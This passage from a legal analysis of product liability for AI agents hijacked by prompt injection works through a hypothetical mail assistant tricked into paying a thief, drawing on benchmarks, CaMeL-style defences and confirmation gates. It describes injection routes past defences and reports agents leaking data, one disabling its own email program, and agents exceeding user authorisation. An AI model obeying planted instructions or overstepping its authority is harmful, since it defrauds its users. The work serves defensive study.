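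A maker could fairly object to these numbers. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their automated search received each filter's confidence score after every try, which a thief emailing a hosted mail assistant would not see. They tested whether a capable attacker could break each defence, not how often criminals do. The 96% is therefore a poor forecast of what will happen to an ordinary owner. The 2% is a poor forecast too, because a thief hoping for $88,000 has no reason to use only the attacks that the maker has already tested.

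Training an agent on more attacks can make it easier to hijack. Developers often run an automated tool against an agent, keep every attack that works and train the agent on the collection, a practice that *PIPETTE* (2026) calls purple-teaming. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the paper's experiment, in which two tools attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three attacks that were new to both copies. The most successful of these hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other copy.

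Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks worked against the untrained model. But the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers think the attack tools found a few tricks and reworded them thousands of times, so the model learned to resist those tricks but few others.

Their own system rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. One of the trained models also completed slightly more ordinary tasks, 64.95% compared with 61.86% before training. This helps a claimant answer the argument that making a model more resistant must make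 it less useful. However, the experiment used small models, so a commercial maker could question whether the result applies to its own.

A maker does not prove much by telling a jury that it trained its agent on thousands of attacks. The claimant's expert should ask how many different techniques those attacks used and whether the maker then tested the agent against attacks not included in its training.

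### One attempt and a hundred

An attack success rate usually describes a single attempt, but a thief can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the thief has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in a hundred. PYMNTS describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and calls the problem unsolved.

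But real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark of very strong attacks run by the security company Gray Swan. The middle column below shows the formula's estimates, based on the measured rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
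|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist nearly every attack, so later attempts are mostly on the hard ones. An expert who extrapolated from a single-attempt rate to many attempts would be easy to challenge on cross-examination. A rate measured over many attempts is better, when the maker has one.

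A court also needs to be clear about which risk it is measuring. It needs the average success rate to compare a design's costs and benefits across all users, as in the earlier worked example, and the rate over many attempts to decide how safe one firm was from a thief who kept trying. A thief who doesn't care whom he robs can send one email each to 500 firms. If each email has a 1% chance of working, he has a 99% chance of hijacking at least one assistant, though each firm's own risk is only 1%.

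### Rates published in 2026

Developers report attack success rates in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. These rates can depend as much on the setting as on the model. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, with up to 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

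Newer models do much better in attack tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for its July 2026 model. OpenAI's figures appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The rates below are for indirect injection, the kind that threatens the mail assistant.

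| Model | Setting | Attacker and attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive, one attempt | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 test scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
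| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's agent tests | OpenAI's automated attacker, rate per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | OpenAI's own test, October 2026 | 2.87% | Cross |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell for about 0.05% of direct attacks, and its GPT-6 Sol fell for 0.01%. A maker that advertised only those figures would mislead buyers of a mail assistant, because instructions planted in emails are indirect attacks.

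Opus 5's record of no hijacks in a browser is remarkable, given how badly earlier Claude models did at similar work. But by a standard statistical rule of thumb, no hijacks in 129 independent scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. The browser result is also weak evidence about the safety of an assistant that reads invoices and calls a payment service.

These figures also do not show whether Anthropic's model or OpenAI's is safer, because each company used different attacks and scenarios. A proper comparison requires the same attacks under the same conditions. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time, which is the kind of control a court would want.

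The largest independent test was a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed. Gray Swan designed it with the British and American government AI institutes and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Gray Swan reports that they made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model. The concealment matters in court because one of Wade's factors is whether users could have protected themselves by taking care.

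Some alarming statistics come from assessments of agents' risks and defences rather than from counts of successful hijacks. The headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) says that only 11% of agents survive a hostile document. The assessment it describes scored 100 agents on how exposed they were, how much damage they could do and what controls they had. The 11% is the share that combined high exposure with strong defences, so a claimant's lawyer would be wrong to present it as a test result.

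### When a competitor's model is safer

The company that built the mail assistant chose its model, so a claimant can propose the same assistant with a different model, which is a very concrete alternative design. The claimant then needs a test that ran the same attacks on both models.

Attack success rates in such tests differ widely between models. On the Gray Swan benchmark where Opus 4.5 reached 63% after 100 attempts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which compares Anthropic's models on a benchmark of 19 scenarios, reports an even wider gap between two of them in early 2026. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview, whose rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts.

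The maker may be able to explain a gap like that. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card in April, two months after Opus 4.6, and at first gave the model only to selected organizations. A builder that sold an assistant that spring could not have used it. A safer model may also cost too much for a $20 subscription, respond too slowly, or refuse too many of the owner's legitimate requests. The law of alternative designs already recognizes each of these reasons, and the maker should be able to support them with figures.

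Suppose the maker has no such reason and never looked at a rival model that sold at the same price, did the same work and was a tenth as easy to hijack. The gap would then be strong evidence that the maker's design was defective, whether or not injection can ever be fixed. A small difference, such as 2.0% against 2.9%, would be much weaker evidence even if both numbers had come from the same test, because the Third Restatement does not require the safest design on the market.

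The claimant must also show that the better model would probably have stopped this hijack. That depends on the ratio between the two models' attack success rates. On Gray Swan's general test, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Even if every attack that beat Opus 5 would also have beaten Opus 4.8, Opus 5 would have stopped about 64% of the attacks that beat Opus 4.8 (1 − 2.0/5.5). That meets the more-likely-than-not standard if the test resembles the real attack. In Claude for Chrome without safeguards, the rate was 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% for Opus 4.5. The same arithmetic gives a minimum of only 42%, so a claimant with no other evidence would lose on causation.

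If attacks succeed at about the same rate against all the available models, the claimant cannot fault the choice of model, and a court has no reason to treat the model's remaining weakness as a defect in this maker's product. The claimant would have to look for a better design in another part of the product.

### What the maker's own tests prove

By late 2026 the largest developers routinely tested for injection before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on it, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 does too. A developer that publishes a 3% attack success rate cannot later call a hijack unforeseeable. American courts generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it, so a jury could see the card.

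The builder of the mail assistant did not write the card, but the claimant can still use it to show what the builder could have learned before choosing the model. If the builder relied on the zero for Opus 4.6 in coding and ignored the 17.8% in a graphical interface, it used the figure for a different kind of product. If it ran no tests of its own on invoices and payments, that would also count against it, because a comment in the Third Restatement makes sellers responsible for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed.

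A maker that measures and publishes its failure rate gives claimants evidence, but a maker that does not test gains little, because courts judge it by what reasonable testing would have found. Good results also help the defence. If an outside tester found a 2.0% failure rate after 15 attempts on the best model the maker could buy, the maker has a solid answer to the claim that it should have used a better model.

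The quality of the testing will also come under scrutiny. In October 2025, researchers from three leading developers showed that attack success rates near zero on fixed tests could rise above 90%. After that, a maker could hardly claim that a fixed test alone had reassured it. The claimant should ask for both published and internal results, including success rates over many attempts and results for any safeguard the maker tested but chose not to ship.

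## Sandboxing and limits on what the agent can do

The maker of the mail assistant can also assume that planted instructions will sometimes work, and sandbox the agent so that even if hijacked, it can reach only limited data, tools and networks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this containment as a separate problem from keeping hostile text away from the agent. Sandboxing is useful to a claimant because it doesn't require anyone to solve prompt injection first.

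### Least privilege, isolation and network limits

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. An assistant that pays a firm's regular suppliers needs permission to pay only those suppliers, up to some limit, and does not need to open letters from the bank. But an agent that works through its owner's login can do whatever the owner can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns businesses that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorized to take.

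Isolated execution means running the agent on a separate machine, usually a virtual one, that holds only what the agent needs. OpenClaw, the agent software that Shapira and colleagues tested, would by default have access to every file, credential and service on a personal computer. The researchers gave each agent its own virtual machine, which let them grant access one service at a time, such as read-only access to a calendar. This kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers but did not protect what was inside the virtual machines. The agents had email accounts and unrestricted use of the command line, and they still disclosed sensitive information, while one disabled its own email program.

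Network limits restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, to keep an attacker from sending stolen data anywhere else. Microsoft had such a list in Copilot, but the EchoLeak attack got past it. A list helps only if an attacker cannot send data out through one of the approved sites.

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a desktop assistant that is allowed only to find and move files. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

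### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions for serious harm into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change something or communicate with the outside world. A developer can restrict a power instead of removing it. In Meta's example, an email bot can still send messages, but only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

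The mail assistant has all three properties. Meta advises that such an agent "should not be permitted to operate autonomously" and needs human approval or another reliable check. A claimant could show a jury that advice. The guidance comes from one company and isn't binding, and Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within it, such as background work where approvals are disruptive or ineffective. Still, a maker that launched an unattended payment agent after October 2025 would need to explain why it thought the advice was wrong.

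An agent may also swap one property for another partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the internet, then permanently gives up outside communication before opening internal systems. The mail assistant can't do quite the same, because it has to use at least the amount from a stranger's email to make a payment. A safe version has to control what information passes from the email to the payment.

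### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The owner asks for the phone bill to be paid, and software pays the stored account |
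| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside material | The assistant plans to read the calendar and email the owner's boss, and a calendar entry cannot add a third step |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call examines each document and returns a restricted answer | One call per file answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The reading model stores an address that the planning model can use but not see |
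| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | The program finds invoices, extracts the amounts and pays them |
| Context minimization | Software deletes text from the context once the model no longer needs it | A customer's message becomes a database query, and the message is gone before the model writes its reply |

The map-reduce design suits invoices well. A malicious file can cause the agent to count it as an invoice, but its sender could have done the same with a convincing fake, and the file cannot affect how the agent treats any other file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several designs, since no single one is likely to stop every threat.

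### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, from Google and ETH Zurich (Debenedetti et al., 2025), is the best-known example of the code-then-execute design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
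2. Another piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. When the program needs something from an email, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

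The planning model never reads the email, so the email cannot add a step to the program. In the dual-LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023, however, a planted instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL labels that address as coming from an untrusted email, so the policy can stop the message.

For the request to deal with the overnight mail, the mail assistant's program might look like this:

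```
for email in overnight_mail():
    if reader("Is this an invoice?", email):
        bill = reader("Find the account and amount", email)
        pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
    else:
        show_owner(reader("Summarise this", email))
```

The fifth email contains instructions to forward the firm's letters from its bank and to pay a certain account. The forwarding fails because no line of the program forwards anything. The payment is harder to stop because the program does contain a line that pays invoices, and the quarantined model may well return the thief's account number. The label on that number protects the owner when combined with a policy that only accounts on the supplier list may receive money without approval, but without such a policy CaMeL would pay the thief.

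A claimant who proposes CaMeL therefore has to say which policies it should have enforced. The claimant may not need the rest of CaMeL, because a supplier list inside the payment service would have stopped the same $88,000 payment and is far easier to explain to a jury. CaMeL matters more for the bank letters, since a general mail assistant cannot easily do without the ability to send email.

### What the tests measured

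AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these designs, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in an office, a bank, a messaging service and a travel agency. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, with and without its policies. They also tested RANDORI, their own successor to CaMeL. The attack totals below include only runs that finished.

| System | Model | Tasks solved with no attack | Attacks resisted |
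|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |

The test had only 16 tasks, each repeated three times, so the percentages are rough, and it did not include a wholly undefended agent. But a maker's expert would point out that the policies stopped the last one per cent or so of attacks and also prevented nearly half of the work. Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss in another system, TypeGuard, which solved 15 of 21 messaging tasks without policies and 8 with them.

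The claimant's expert should ask which attacks the separation stopped by itself. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, such as forwarding the bank letters. In the other 47, the program already contained what the attacker needed, such as the payment line. An average over all 144 therefore overstates the protection that separation would give an assistant whose main job is paying invoices.

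RANDORI recovers much of the lost work by letting the planning model write exceptions into its program before it sees any outside text. For example, the program may state that the contents of a particular file can determine a payment. Both attacks that beat RANDORI exploited such an exception. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues note that the same case came up in CaMeL's original evaluation, which classed it as outside the attacks CaMeL was meant to stop. The case closely resembles a forged invoice, so these designs are weakest against the most common fraud that the mail assistant's owner faces.

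In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with and without CaMeL. They adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each setup. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The rate without CaMeL varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5.

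Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's effect on ordinary work using 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Even without any security policies, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The maker of an assistant built on GPT-5.5 could tell a jury that CaMeL would have left a good deal of its customers' work undone and prevented no attack in the test. But Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the lack of prevented attacks may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark and that adaptive attackers might do better, so a fixed test can understate the value of confinement.

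A builder can also adopt CaMeL and still lose its protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction planted in the applicant database reached the last agent as part of the first agent's orders, and the last agent emailed the data to an outsider. Their fix passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack in their tests got past it. It lowered task completion by about another three points on average, and by less than one for the strongest models. Garby and colleagues found other leaks in CaMeL's interpreter, which can fail to track a secret when the secret's value makes a program skip a step.

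### What a confined agent can still get wrong

These designs control which actions the agent takes better than they control what the actions contain. Suppose an owner asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can change the message. It might also make the assistant hide private information in a reply to the attacker, using invisible characters. The overnight mail program has a similar weakness in its last line, where a stranger's email can determine what the owner reads in the summary.

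Outside text can also affect which part of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The agents' plans included steps for closing cookie notices, since most websites have them. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site, and every click was part of the approved plan.

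Other tasks are difficult because the next step depends on what a stranger wrote. If an owner says, "Reply to this email with whatever the sender needs," a planner that has not read the email cannot know whether to look in the calendar, the accounts or the contracts folder. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks to fixing the plan before seeing the data. *Kaer* (2026) describes a system that makes a new plan when part of a task fails. It solved 8 of 14 test tasks, and the others typically depended on something the agent could learn only along the way, such as where the data was. In some of those, the original plan had missed a source but every step still reported success, so nothing triggered a new plan.

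### Whether the maker could have used these designs

Least privilege easily passes the feasibility test, but whether CaMeL passes depends on the date of the hijack. A month after Willison's April 2025 article, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) described CaMeL as a promising prototype that needed much more work before businesses could rely on it, including formal proofs and protection against timing leaks. By 2026 the code for CaMeL and for Fides, a related Microsoft design, was public, and Foerster and colleagues built on both. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that a design with an ordinary agent loop and no separate planner was similarly useful to CaMeL on AgentDojo. The design blocked every attack but one, in which the agent booked the right hotel and then quoted a review that recommended another.

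These results come from research systems tested on benchmarks, so they do not establish that anyone sells a mail assistant built this way. Simpler limits have reached products, including those that Bankr and Cline added after their hijacks. In a lawsuit over a mid-2025 hijack, an expert would find it much harder to defend a proposal for full CaMeL than one for a supplier list.

CaMeL requires a moderate amount of extra computing, and related systems can require far more. In the screen-based tests, CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the version built on Fides used almost 30 times as many because it called the planner again at every step. The builder must also describe in advance what each tool returns, since the planner cannot see the results. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider that a modest, one-time job. Somebody also has to decide what the policies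 should contain and maintain them for as long as the product is on sale.

It makes sense to assess these additions separately in the risk-utility comparison. The supplier list has little downside and stops the largest loss. Separating the two models protects the bank letters, but the assistant completes fewer tasks. Strict policies on every flow of data might prevent the assistant from doing half of its work. A jury could accept the first two additions and reject the third.

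### The same product made safer, or a different product

A maker may object that the claimant is describing a different product. *Design Patterns* gives this objection some support. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that their designs deliberately stop agents from performing arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. If a customer bought an agent because it would attempt anything, an agent that attempts only what its maker foresaw is arguably a different product. The Texas Supreme Court accepted a related argument about a multi-purpose loader in *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), which a later section discusses.

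The objection that limits make an agent less useful is weak for an invoice reader. The part that reads the invoice never needs to choose the next action, so the maker can confine it to returning a payee, an amount and a due date. Ordinary software can then check the account against the supplier list, and the customer loses almost nothing. Even for a broader email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think untrusted text should very rarely determine which actions the agent takes, so separating planning from reading would not reduce its usefulness for most purposes.

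A browser agent is much harder to confine. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, a plan for a computer task needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for an AgentDojo task, because the planner had to prepare for screens it could not see. They report that the confined agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. However, they counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, which assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. Someone using the agent to book flights cannot try five times and keep the best result. On a single attempt, the confined agent solved 31 of the 109 tasks in that comparison, or 28%. A maker could fairly say that the confined agent is no longer the product its customers wanted.

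Coding agents raise the same difficulty, since they are most useful when they can read other people's code and documentation. The safest version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider would see only a strictly formatted list of the functions in that code, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most and no explanations or examples, and few programmers would pay for such a limited agent. Meta suggests a milder limit for a coding agent inside a company, which is to let it read only sources from trusted authors.

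But an open-ended agent can lose a different power and remain useful. Meta's browser research assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, but it runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins. If a hijacked browser agent emptied a claimant's bank account, the claimant could propose that design, with the account available only in a separate session. The agent's task at the time also matters. Cline's bot used a powerful general model, but its job was to sort bug reports from the public, and it didn't need any route to the company's software releases to do that.

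The best evidence on the objection is probably in the maker's own records, which show what tasks customers give the agent. An expert can work out how many of those tasks a confined version would fail. If the mail assistant's customers mostly pay the same thirty suppliers, an assistant that pays only those suppliers is the same product. The maker has a stronger argument that confinement would change the product if customers mostly ask the assistant to find and hire new contractors.

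### A confined mode that is off by default

Suppose the mail assistant had a setting that restricted payments to listed suppliers, but the setting was off when the owner installed the assistant. The maker will say that it offered a safer design and the owner turned it down. The claimant will reply that the setting proves the safer design was practical, and the maker can hardly argue that a setting it had already built was too expensive to build.

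An owner who has never heard of planted instructions has no reason to look for the setting, so leaving it off doesn't mean the owner turned it down. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he has not fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, and says that any design requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him nervous. OpenAI wrote its enterprise guide for companies with security teams. A four-person firm that never opened the settings page has not made a decision, but a bank that leaves the setting off after its own team has studied the risk has made one, and the maker should get credit for having offered the bank that choice.

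Turning the mode on by default would also have cost the maker very little, since the code already existed. The main burden would fall on customers who want open payments, who would have to change a setting once. The maker could reply that a restrictive default drives customers away or gets them into the habit of switching it off without reading the explanation. The maker's records would help to settle this too. If most customers who tried the mode kept it, the maker has little excuse for leaving it off.

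An owner who switched off a confined mode after a clear explanation has a much weaker claim. The claim might survive if the mode was so crude that it blocked half the owner's ordinary work, as CaMeL's policies did in the banking tests, and the maker could have offered a supplier list instead.

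## Confirmation gates, warnings and disclaimers

Some customers need an assistant that can pay new recipients, so a fixed supplier list will not suit them. The usual compromise is a confirmation gate, which requires the agent to get the user's approval before acting. Makers also publish warnings about prompt injection, and their terms often disclaim responsibility for losses. After a hijack, the maker will argue that the user should have refused the payment, should have heeded the warning, or had agreed to bear the loss.

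### Three kinds of gate

The simplest gate requires an agent to get the user's approval before nearly every action. In 2025, for example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could read files freely but needed permission to change them or to run most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls the drawback "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they are approving.

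A maker can instead have the agent ask only about risky actions. Anthropic did this with a sandbox in which Claude Code works freely inside chosen folders and contacts approved servers, asking the user only when it tries to go beyond those limits. Anthropic found that this cut requests by 84% in its own use. The mail assistant could likewise pay regular suppliers without asking and request approval only before paying an unfamiliar account. The maker has to decide in advance what counts as risky, which is fairly easy for payments and harder for messages. Forwarding a bank letter to the firm's accountant is routine, but forwarding it to a stranger could do serious harm.

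In the newest kind of gate, a second model approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other apps would follow.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps. One program scans whatever the agent reads and, if it finds a likely injection, adds a warning to the agent's context. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead. A separate model checks the others, first with a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then with longer reasoning about anything it flagged. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and prompts the user.

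Anthropic shows the second model only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the outside text, to keep a planted instruction from fooling it too. In the mail assistant, this gate should stop the agent from forwarding the bank letters, because the owner never asked for anything like that. The payment is harder to judge, because the owner did ask the assistant to deal with the mail, and a model that cannot see the fifth email cannot tell a thief's account from a new supplier's. It would have to block both or allow both, so a person still needs to check payments to new accounts.

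### How carefully people check

Claude Code users approved 93% of requests in Anthropic's earlier count and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates are not alarming in themselves. An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers provides more useful evidence. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

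Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers had none of their own code or money at risk, and a business owner might check a payment from the firm's account more carefully. But the testers' stakes did not change during a session, so low stakes do not explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

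Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about the plan's quality rather than security. Still, people evidently read what the agent shows them when it asks less often and about something they care about.

These figures change the result of the earlier example, which assumed that a $1 gate removes 55% of losses. If users caught only 13.6% of hijacks, the gate would save about 82 cents of the $6 expected loss, and a maker could reasonably leave it out. If the average loss were $3,000, the gate would save $8.16 and be well worth including. A gate that asks only about large payments to new accounts should cost less and work better, because it interrupts users less and gives them more reason to look.

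Either side could use the experiment. If the assistant had no confirmation gate, the maker will argue that one would have achieved little. If the owner clicked through a gate, the owner will argue that the maker knew it achieved little.

The evidence on gates run by a second model is more encouraging but also limited. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when its coding agent, Codex, had full access, and 5.83% when a second model reviewed its actions. This reduction of about 69% is enough to help a claimant prove that such a gate would probably have stopped a similar attack. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test shows little about how much auto mode's gate helped.

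Auto mode also makes mistakes when there is no attacker. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

### What the user has to see

If the mail assistant displays "Approve payment to finish processing your mail?", an owner who clicks "yes" has approved a payment they know almost nothing about. A useful request would show the payee, the account and the amount, along with the facts that the firm has never paid this account and that the account number came from a stranger's email.

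Ordinary software should fill in those details from the payment request. If the model writes the description instead, a hijacked model can write a reassuring one. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its second model because they might lead it to a bad decision, and a tired owner reviewing a payment at the end of the day needs the same protection.

The description must also cover what the action will do. Auto mode treats a chain of commands as a single action, and when the agent writes a script and then runs it, the second model judges the script's contents. A person who sees only a file name cannot judge them. The agent must also be prevented from pressing the confirmation button itself, because a browser agent that clicks on whatever is on the screen poses a real risk of doing so.

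Financial companies have already adopted or proposed gates like this. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. *You don’t want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reports that the German bank Scalable Capital let customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok from August 2026. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. A claimant could cite this combination of required approval and prohibited actions as evidence that a safer design was practical.

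### Relying on a person to supervise

If a confirmation gate fails because nobody was paying attention, its maker will be in a position similar to Tesla's in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

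Tesla argued that it had never meant Autopilot to replace a driver's attention, but the law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that Tesla's own descriptions of Autopilot made bold claims. On August 1, 2025, after a trial on defective design and failure to warn, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

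Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (Electrek), where the case was still pending in August. In July, a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court to throw out the verdict, objecting to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, the maker of an agent could argue that it had no duty to add a confirmation gate that few competitors offered.

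For now the case is one jury's verdict, which binds no other court, but it shows that a jury can hold a maker liable even when the human supervisor was mostly to blame. The comparison with agents is imperfect because McGee had seconds to react, while an owner can study an approval request for as long as necessary. The maker of the mail assistant can therefore argue more strongly that it gave its user a fair chance. The comparison is closer for a product that asks for approval sixty times a day, because the maker can predict that the user's attention will lapse. It is closer still for an agent that works unattended while its maker expects the owner to step in if something goes wrong.

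### Whether a warning excuses the design

Under comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement, a seller could assume that buyers would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe if they followed the warning was not defective. Comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement rejects this. A maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the danger in place. The drafters reasoned that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow them.

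Comment l draws on *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), in which a garbage truck's compacting machinery caught a worker's foot. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a manufacturer cannot meet its whole responsibility to workers just by warning them. If a slight design change would prevent a serious injury, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by giving a warning instead. The court treated the warning as one factor in deciding whether the manufacturer had been negligent.

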